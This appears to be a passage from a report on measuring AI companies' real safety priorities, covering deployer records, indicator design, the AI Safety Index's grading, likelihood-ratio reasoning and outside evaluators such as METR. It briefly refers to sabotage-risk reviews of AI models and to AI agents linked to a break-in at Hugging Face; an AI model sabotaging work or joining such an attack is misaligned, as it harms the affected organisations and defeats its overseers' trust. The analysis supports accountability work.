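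Minab does not prove that Anthropic broke its own rules, but the rule about human decisions is no comfort either. If an officer approved the strike because of an old record, the military obeyed the rule and the children still died. The fairer criticism is that Anthropic supplied a model for this work on a condition it could not check, which it could have known beforehand. Military secrecy partly explains why it could not check, but a contract could require the customer to report how long reviews took and how often officers rejected the AI's suggestions, without naming any target.

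### Records to ask a deployer for

Buyers and regulators could ask hospitals, banks and employers for much the same figures. The override rate, which is the share of the AI's recommendations that staff changed, means little without an error rate. Suppose later checks show that a bank's lending tool was wrong in 6 percent of cases, and staff overrode it in 1 percent. Even if every override was correct, staff caught only a sixth of the errors. If the tool was wrong in only 1 percent of cases, the same override rate could mean that staff caught every error. A deployer can learn more by slipping a few cases with known errors into the queue and counting how many the reviewers catch.

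A deployer that reports how many cases its staff reviewed should also report how long they spent on them. A recruiter who reviews 400 applications in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. That may be enough to confirm that an applicant has a required license, but not to judge whether the software wrongly scored the applicant's work history. The deployer should also say how it chose the cases, because reviewing only the applicants the tool accepted cannot reveal good applicants it rejected.

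For every serious fault, the deployer should record when the fault began, when someone noticed it and when the system stopped. A tool that handles 200 cases an hour will process 14,400 during a three-day delay. It also matters who may switch the system off without permission, and when anyone last did. A hospital that no longer has enough staff to sort patients by hand may be unable to switch its system off safely.

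Finally, an outsider should ask how many AI systems the organization has considered, rejected and withdrawn, and why. Turning down a tool that would have saved money is one of the few sacrifices that deployers make often enough for outsiders to count. If a hospital has assessed 30 tools and approved all 30, its assessment may be a formality, although a hospital that considers only well-tested products will also reject few. The reasons for a recent rejection, along with the test results and the savings given up, would help show whether a hospital's assessments are serious. A large buyer can require this information in its contracts. Job applicants and patients seldom can, so regulators would have to request it on their behalf.

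## Choosing indicators and combining them into a judgement

An analyst who has studied an organization's statements, budgets and decisions can easily end up with dozens of figures that support conflicting conclusions. Before combining them into a judgement, the analyst has to decide which to include and how much weight to give each.

### Five tests for an indicator

An indicator is a figure that people track because it should change along with something they can't measure directly, which here is an organization's revealed priority. A good indicator passes five tests:

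1. It concerns a choice that had a price, such as lost sales or a later launch.
2. It matches a commitment that the analyst defined beforehand. A figure on grants, for instance, can't show whether a company kept a promise about testing.
3. Outsiders can check it, if necessary through an auditor.
4. An organization can't easily improve the figure without improving its conduct.
5. Organizations that give safety high priority get clearly different results from those that don't.

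Outsiders can easily count the safety papers a developer publishes, but the count is a poor measure of commitment to safety. A developer can raise it by splitting one project into three papers, and some safety research also makes products easier to sell. The share of launches that a developer delayed because of a safety test is much harder to inflate and much better at distinguishing commitment to safety from commercial interest, but outsiders usually can't see the records.

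Many indicators are either hard to observe or weak evidence of commitment to safety. Organizations mostly make the choices that require real sacrifice in private, and much of what they put on their websites required little. An analyst who insists on public data will therefore tend to measure documents. The remedy is to ask for access to better records and to give the public figures less weight until access is granted.

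### Ten indicators

In this table, "partly exists" means someone has collected such data for at least a few companies, and "proposal" means no developer is known to publish the figure regularly.

| Indicator | Formula | Source | Status | Likely way of gaming it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal safety share | Change in safety staff or computing power / change in the total | Internal records, through an auditor | Proposal | Relabel product work as safety |
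| Releases changed by test results | Releases delayed, restricted or canceled because of a safety test / all releases considered | Release records and dated test reports | Proposal, though single cases are public | Announce an unrealistic date, then "delay" |
| Recorded vetoes | Safety objections upheld / objections raised | Minutes of release meetings | Proposal | Discourage objections, or uphold trivial ones |
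| Promises kept on time | Promises kept by the due date / all promises due | Public documents and company replies | Partly exists | Promise only what is easy |
| Balance of rule changes | (Rules tightened − rules loosened) / all rules changed | Dated versions of safety frameworks | Data exist, score is a proposal | Add many small rules to offset one large loss |
| Timing of loosened rules | Days from loosening a rule to the next release it would have restricted | Framework versions and release dates | Data partly exist, score is a proposal | Loosen rules well before they matter |
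| Support for binding pledges | Own pledges the company has backed writing into law / own pledges covered by proposed laws | Letters, testimony and lobbying records | Partly exists | Back a bill that has no chance, or oppose it through a trade group |
| Time to disclose incidents | Median days from first internal alert to public disclosure | Incident reports and court documents | Partly exists | Define "incident" narrowly |
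| Treatment of staff who raise concerns | Share still in post after a year / same share among comparable colleagues | Personnel records, through an auditor, and anonymous surveys | Proposal | Settle quietly, or never record the concern |
| Evidence released by outside evaluators | Important findings published with their evidence / all important findings | Evaluators' reports | Partly exists | Choose a friendly evaluator or a narrow question |

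For a deployer, the second indicator becomes the share of AI tools that the deployer rejected, restricted or withdrew after testing them on its own cases. Most of the other indicators need no change.

These formulas can mislead anyone who uses them mechanically. Counting changed releases, for example, requires knowing why each one changed. Mowshowitz suggests several plausible reasons why Anthropic kept one model for internal use in 2026. The model might have been too specialized to sell or too dangerous to release, or Anthropic might have worried that it would speed up others' work. Only a dated test result and a decision that cites it would justify adding this model to the count.

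The veto rate can improve while conditions get worse. Suppose safety staff object to 12 launches in a year and managers uphold three of the objections, a rate of 25 percent. The staff conclude that objecting is mostly a waste of time, so the next year they object only to the four worst launches. If managers again uphold three, the rate rises to 75 percent. The analyst should report the number of objections alongside the rate, and ask staff anonymously whether they held any back.

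Counting rule changes has a similar weakness. Anthropic's February 2026 revision removed one promise, to pause regardless of what its rivals did, and added three duties. If each counts as one change, the balance is (3 − 1) / 4, or +0.5, which suggests a clear tightening even though the removed promise could have been far more burdensome than the three new duties combined. An analyst should list the changes with a rough estimate of how burdensome each is, and use the balance only when the burdens are similar.

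The timing of a loosened rule matters only if the old rule would have affected the next release. OpenAI added its clause about competitors a day before releasing o3, but the clause made no difference to that model, so the timing is weak evidence of a motive.

The time a company takes to disclose an incident depends on which event it is counted from. OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in one day after linking its agents to the attack, eight days after the attack ended, and 24 days after staff looked into an alert about the agents' message board. The table counts from the first internal alert because a company that counts from when it understood an incident can shorten the measured delay by investigating slowly. But some early alerts would have meant little to anyone at the time, so the analyst should give the later dates too.

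It is hard to judge how a company treats staff who raise concerns, mainly because so few do. Suppose five employees raised concerns last year and two of them have left, compared with 15 percent of similar colleagues. Even if raising a concern made no difference, the chance of two or more of the five leaving would be about 16 percent. The departure rate is therefore useful only over several years, or alongside evidence about why people left. According to the Future of Life Institute, Meta's whistleblowing policy scored reasonably well, but the company was actively enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which forbids someone to criticize it.

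Support for binding pledges deserves more weight when keeping them is likely to require major sacrifices later. Anthropic would have conceded much more by backing a law that enforced its own promise to pause than it did by endorsing SB 53.

### How the AI Safety Index produces its grades

The best-known attempt to combine such evidence is the AI Safety Index, which also uses the questionnaire discussed earlier. For the Summer 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute collected evidence up to June 3 on 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts in AI research and governance then gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew best, weighting the indicators within a domain as they liked. The institute averaged their grades into a score for each domain, then averaged the six domain scores into an overall score.

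The institute uses the American grading scale, where an A is 4.0, a B 3.0, a C 2.0, a D 1.0 and an F 0, and a plus or minus changes the value by 0.3. Anthropic scored highest with 2.66, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. Mistral scored lowest with 0.33.

The method has several advantages. The reviewers grade against absolute standards, so all nine companies could do well, or all could do badly. The institute publishes the evidence the reviewers saw, so anyone can check it for mistakes. Expert discretion also makes the index harder to game than a fixed formula would, since a company can't know which indicator will matter most to a reviewer.

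But discretion makes a grade harder to interpret. The current harms domain has nine indicators, four of which are scores on safety benchmarks. Suppose a company deserves an A on the benchmarks and an F on everything else. A reviewer who puts three quarters of the weight on benchmarks gives it a B, one who puts a quarter on them gives it a D, and the average is a C. A company that both reviewers consider mediocre in every respect also gets a C. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell the two cases apart. Publishing the range of grades without the reviewers' names would help.

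Averaging the domains equally also gives some indicators more influence than others. The safety frameworks domain has four indicators, while information sharing has ten. If reviewers weighted indicators evenly within each domain, each framework indicator would make up about 4.2 percent of the overall score and each information-sharing indicator about 1.7 percent.

Small differences in score mean little. Z.ai scored 0.88 and Alibaba Cloud 0.87. If three reviewers graded a domain and one changed a C− to a C, the overall score would rise by 0.3 / (3 × 6), or about 0.017, enough to reverse that order. Letter grades can also exaggerate a difference. OpenAI's 2.28 is just below the 2.3 that corresponds to a C+, and the institute's report gives it a C in the table of grades and a C+ in the text.

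Anthropic's letter grade is at least as high as OpenAI's in all six domains, and OpenAI's is at least as high as Google DeepMind's. So no weighting of the letters can reverse the order of those three, though some could produce a tie. The middle of the table is much less stable. xAI would rise from seventh place to fifth on the letter grades if the current harms domain, in which it got an F, were left out.

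### Grades for documents and grades for conduct

One of the main findings of the Future of Life Institute's index is that companies' stated commitments are "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". But companies can also earn credit in the index for statements. Five of the ten information-sharing indicators concern voluntary cooperation: reporting to a G7 process, signing the EU's Code of Practice, adhering to the Seoul commitments, answering the institute's own questionnaire, and endorsing an October 2025 statement that calls for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree it can be made safe.

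These commitments differ greatly in what they require. Signing the EU's Code brings the duties described earlier, whereas endorsing a declaration requires almost nothing unless the signatory then changes its plans. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), the institute's press release for the previous edition, reports that the chief executive of Z.ai had signed the superintelligence statement, but it also describes every company in that edition as racing to build superintelligent systems. In the safety frameworks domain, four companies with no framework got some credit for signing commitments, although one reviewer dismissed these as generic.

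Regrouping the letter grades gives a rough comparison of companies' documents with their conduct. The first column below averages the grades for safety frameworks and information sharing, which depend heavily on what companies publish. The second averages the grades for risk assessment, which covers tests companies have run, and current harms, which covers benchmark results and incidents.

| Company | Frameworks and information sharing | Risk assessment and current harms |
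|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| OpenAI | 2.5 | 2.15 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.35 | 2.15 |
| Meta | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| xAI | 1.0 | 0.35 |
| Z.ai | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| DeepSeek | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Mistral | 0.35 | 0.0 |

The domains share no common scale, so the difference between a company's scores in the two columns is not a reliable measure of hypocrisy. That difference is 0.5 for Anthropic, 0.35 for OpenAI and 0.65 for xAI. Different reviewers graded different domains, and the standard for a B may be tougher in one than in another. No company scores higher in the second column than in the first, but this could be because reviewers graded the domains in the second column more strictly.

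The letter grades are also imprecise. Each of the nine published overall scores is higher than the average of that company's six letter grades (for example, 2.66 against 2.55 for Anthropic), as it would be if the institute rounded its domain grades down. Rounding alone could produce a gap of a few tenths between the columns. The grouping is debatable too, since publishing the instructions given to a model is conduct as well as communication.

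The two columns are more useful for judging how much separate evidence the index contains. Their correlation across the nine companies is about .97. Companies that write good frameworks may also run good tests, but a reviewer's general impression of a company may have influenced several grades, and companies that disclose little do badly in both columns. The institute acknowledges that it has difficulty telling poor transparency from poor practice. It would therefore be wrong to treat the six grades as six independent findings.

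Reviewers also disagreed about what to infer from missing evidence. When they graded governance at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some found little to evaluate, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers there. A fixed rule for scoring missing evidence would make those grades easier to compare.

### Comparing companies and following one company

The index ranks companies against each other, but people often want to know whether one company is becoming more careful. An indicator that is useful for the first purpose can be misleading for the second. Suppose company A makes 20 specific promises and tests each model for eight weeks, while company B makes five promises and tests for three weeks. A year later, A makes 30 promises and tests for six weeks, and B makes ten and tests for two. The company with more promises tested for longer in both years, but each company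 tested for less time as it made more promises.

Tobias Dienlin, Philipp Masur and Sabine Trepte separated the two comparisons in a study of online privacy. They surveyed 1,403 people in Germany three times, six months apart, starting in May 2014. People who were more concerned about privacy than others shared slightly less personal information (a correlation of −.09). When people were more concerned than usual, they also shared slightly less than usual (−.10). Both results are evidence against the privacy paradox, although the correlations are small and the respondents reported their own behavior.

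The results for attitudes give anyone studying companies more reason for caution. The researchers asked people how sensible it was to disclose ten kinds of information and how often they disclosed each one. The correlation between the two was .66 between people, but only .15 within the same person over time. By analogy, the developer with the best framework might well have the best safety practices, but an improvement in its framework could still be a poor indicator that its practices had improved.

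The interval between measurements also matters. A rise in concern did not predict less sharing six months later (the estimated effect was .01). The effect may fade quickly, or it may not exist. An analyst studying companies should decide in advance how soon to expect a new commitment to show up in conduct. Otherwise, the analyst may be tempted to try several intervals and report the one that fits.

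Detecting small effects requires large samples. Dienlin, Masur and Trepte calculated that a study needs 762 people to have a 95 percent chance of detecting a correlation of −.13, the earlier pooled estimate for privacy concern and sharing. They designed their own study to detect effects as small as .10, which required at least 1,293 people.

The index covers nine companies, so an analyst has a 95 percent chance of detecting a correlation only if it is about .90 or stronger. More editions would help only modestly, because companies change slowly. In the German panel, about 74 percent of the variation in concern came from lasting differences between people. If the same were true of companies' scores, four editions would provide 36 scores, but these would be worth only about 11 independent scores for comparing companies. The index can describe the nine companies it covers, but they are far too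 few to establish a general rule about whether statements predict conduct.

Following one company over time avoids some of these problems, because its history, legal structure and founders stay much the same. But the comparison works only if the measure stays the same too. Between the Winter 2025 and Summer 2026 editions, OpenAI's grade fell from C+ to C and xAI's from D to F. The institute kept all 35 earlier indicators, but it added a reviewer and two indicators in the current harms domain, on military use and major safety incidents. Some of the decline may therefore come from changes in the grading rather than in the companies' conduct. The institute could settle this by having the same reviewers grade both editions on the 35 shared indicators.

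### When concern grows with exposure

A change in a company's circumstances can also affect both its words and its conduct. *Data Privacy and Digital Demand* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2022) reports an example from Alipay, a Chinese payment app that hosts more than two million small programs for services such as bike rental. Users have to agree to share certain data with each program they use. The researchers surveyed 14,250 users in July 2020 and matched their answers with records of what they shared.

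Over the next 17 months, users who said they were unconcerned about sharing data with these programs authorized an average of 22.5 of them, compared with 24.6 for concerned users and 23.8 for very concerned users. The survey question and the records covered the same kind of sharing, so a mismatch between a general question and a specific act can't explain the result.

The concerned users did act on their concern. They were more likely than others to cancel permissions they had given and to change the app's default privacy settings, but they also used the programs more often and more extensively. Chen and colleagues conclude that heavy use increases both demand for digital services and worries about privacy. As evidence, they found that after a privacy incident in January 2018, heavy users were more likely than light users to cancel data sharing. Survey respondents were more active than typical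 users, but the researchers found similar patterns in a random sample of 100,000.

A developer that builds very capable models faces greater risks than one that builds weak ones. It will probably issue more warnings, hire more safety staff and have more incidents, even if both would make the same trade-off in the same situation. Raw counts are therefore poor indicators of how much a developer prioritizes safety. If one developer considers 40 launches and stops four, while another considers five and stops one, the first has stopped more launches but a smaller share of them. Even these rates are comparable only if the launches were about equally risky.

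Developers could also use the Alipay result as a convenient defense. A company could claim that its warnings are consistent with its rapid progress because it sees both the dangers and the benefits more clearly than others do. That may answer a charge of insincerity, but it doesn't show that the company gives safety high priority.

### Multiplying the evidence

Likelihood ratios, introduced earlier for single statements, provide a way to combine different kinds of evidence:

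final odds = initial odds × ratio 1 × ratio 2 × ratio 3 × ...

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 40 percent chance that a developer gives safety high priority, which is odds of 2 to 3. The observer then learns that the developer delayed a profitable release after a failed safety test (a likelihood ratio of 3), kept most of its promises on time (2), and backed a law that would make its own pledges binding (2). But the observer also learns that the developer's marginal safety share was far below its average share (0.5). Multiplying the ratios gives 6, so the final odds are 4 to 1, or 80 percent.

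That calculation is valid only if the items are independent once we know whether the company gives safety high priority. They probably aren't, because a company that delays a release after a failed test may be keeping one of its promises by doing so. Suppose that among companies that delayed such a release, 90 percent of the high-priority ones and 75 percent of the others kept most of their promises. Once the observer knows about the delay, the ratio for the promise record is only 0.90 / 0.75, or 1.2. The product of the ratios falls from 6 to 3.6, and the probability falls from 80 to 71 percent.

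The error can become very large when one event appears in several sources. If an observer reads five articles about the same delay and gives each a ratio of 3, the combined ratio is 3⁵, or 243, and the probability rises to 99 percent, compared with 67 percent if the delay is counted once.

Published ratings can overlap in the same way. The Future of Life Institute based its safety-framework indicators on SaferAI's and used evidence that SaferAI supplied. The institute's reviewers did their own grading, but an analyst who multiplied a ratio for SaferAI's score by one for the institute's grade would count much of the same evidence twice.

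Since nobody knows the ratios precisely, the observer should try other plausible values. In this example, the last column shows the final probability when one ratio varies and the others keep their central values:

| Evidence | Central ratio | Plausible range | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed a profitable release after a failed test | 3 | 1.5 to 5 | 55–80% |
| Kept most promises on time, given the delay | 1.2 | 1.1 to 1.5 | 69–75% |
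| Backed a law making its own pledges binding | 2 | 1.2 to 3 | 59–78% |
| Marginal safety share far below average share | 0.5 | 0.3 to 0.8 | 59–79% |

The delay matters most, so the observer should investigate it first, perhaps by finding out whether the product was ready. More work on the promise record would hardly change the answer. The probability ranges from 28 percent, if all four ratios are at the unfavorable end of their ranges, to 92 percent, if all are at the favorable end. It also depends on the starting probability. With the central ratios, an observer who began at 20 percent would end at 47 percent, and one who began at 60 percent would end at 84 percent.

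Although such wide ranges make the result imprecise, writing down the ratios keeps an observer from quietly giving a company's lapses more weight than its sacrifices, and it helps two people who disagree find the item they disagree on. Observers should not rely on the arithmetic in cases that rest on one grave fact. If a company knowingly hid an accident that killed people, an excellent record on nine other indicators would be no reason to trust it.

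The observer also needs to define "high priority" before starting. A developer might accept long delays to prevent attacks with biological weapons but almost none to protect users' mental health. In that case, the observer should calculate a separate probability for each risk, using different evidence, because a single probability would hide the difference.

### What happens when companies aim at the indicators

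Once customers, journalists or regulators rely on an indicator, companies have a reason to improve their score on it in whatever way is easiest. In an earlier example, a promise to let outside evaluators publish without company edits had a ratio of 5. Suppose raters then begin awarding points for this promise, and 50 percent of high-priority companies and 40 percent of the others make it. The ratio falls to 1.25, and the promise loses most of its value as evidence.

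The change may still be good for the public, because more evaluators can now publish freely, and a careless company that lets them will find it harder to hide its faults. Gaming is a bigger problem when a company improves the number without improving its conduct, for example by relabelling its customer-support engineers as safety staff.

Pairing indicators makes them harder to game. A company can inflate its marginal safety share by relabeling staff, but this will probably not increase the number of releases it changes because of safety tests. If a company reports few incidents, auditors can compare its reports with those of regulators, customers and its own employees. Auditors can also choose at random which launches to examine and announce the choice only after companies have closed their records for the year.

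Fixed definitions also help, because an analyst who revises a formula after seeing the results can favor a preferred company without meaning to. If a definition has to change, the analyst should publish the old and new figures side by side for at least a year.

### Evaluators with access to internal records

Most of the better indicators require an outsider to see a company's internal records. The evaluator METR has obtained more of this access than most. It began with the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which examined Anthropic's argument that two of its models posed very little risk of sabotage. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning.

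According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked inside Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, with an effort equal to about two and a half full-time people. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on headcount, AI use and the computing power used for training. METR was measuring how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research, not how much weight the company gave to safety. But an auditor would also need total headcount and computing power to calculate a marginal safety share, so the same kind of access could support several of the proposed indicators.

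Access lets evaluators catch errors that readers would miss. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that the company's summary of a staff survey had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also thought the survey provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because the sample was small and the questions were coarse. It still agreed with Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low, because other evidence supported it. Evaluators should judge whether a company's conclusion is right separately from whether the company has supported it, since a conclusion can be right for reasons the company hasn't shown.

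The value of such reviews depends on the evaluator's independence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives the company's criteria for evaluators, which include expertise and holding no equity in the company under review. It also announces "employee-like access" for METR and work with other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture. Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no payment from Anthropic but received free use of its models, mostly for analyzing data.

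METR still depends on companies for access, and an evaluator that hopes to be invited back has a reason to soften its criticism. METR's published criticisms of Anthropic are good evidence that it has not simply given in to this pressure. But a hostile company would be a harder test, and METR acknowledged after the 2025 pilot that its practices at the time would not withstand a developer trying to game the review.

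Even a modest chance that an evaluator is too friendly to companies makes a favorable verdict much less informative. Suppose a strict evaluator would approve 80 percent of companies that give safety high priority and 20 percent of the others, a ratio of 4. If there is a one-in-four chance that the evaluator would approve any company, the approval rates become 85 and 40 percent, and the ratio falls to about 2.1.

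Publishing the evidence would let other people judge the evaluator. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that outside scientists should have to trust that evaluators aren't lying, but not that they got every difficult judgment right. Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, also thinks talk of "verification" is premature, because companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise to verify. Evaluators should therefore produce new evidence as well as check what companies say.

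Companies have legitimate reasons to keep some evidence secret, and how much the public loses as a result varies. In a March 2026 review of another Anthropic report, METR (2026) described five redactions, four labeled as protecting intellectual property and one as protecting public safety. It judged that publishing the five passages would have had some downside for Anthropic without telling the public much more about the risk.

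Anthropic's redactions to the November assessment, described earlier, removed much more important evidence. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers know roughly what is missing, but they can't check METR's reasoning. Access to the redacted evidence would not have settled every question for them. METR reports that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very uncertain about how to combine it.

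Assessing how much priority a company gives safety could require less confidential information than assessing how fast its research moves. To check the veto rate, an evaluator could pick ten launches at random and publish when safety staff objected to each one, who decided, how long the delay lasted, and whether the company's records support its stated reason. None of that would require describing how the models work. The company could ask to withhold a detail, but a second evaluator that the company did not choose could decide whether the request was justified.
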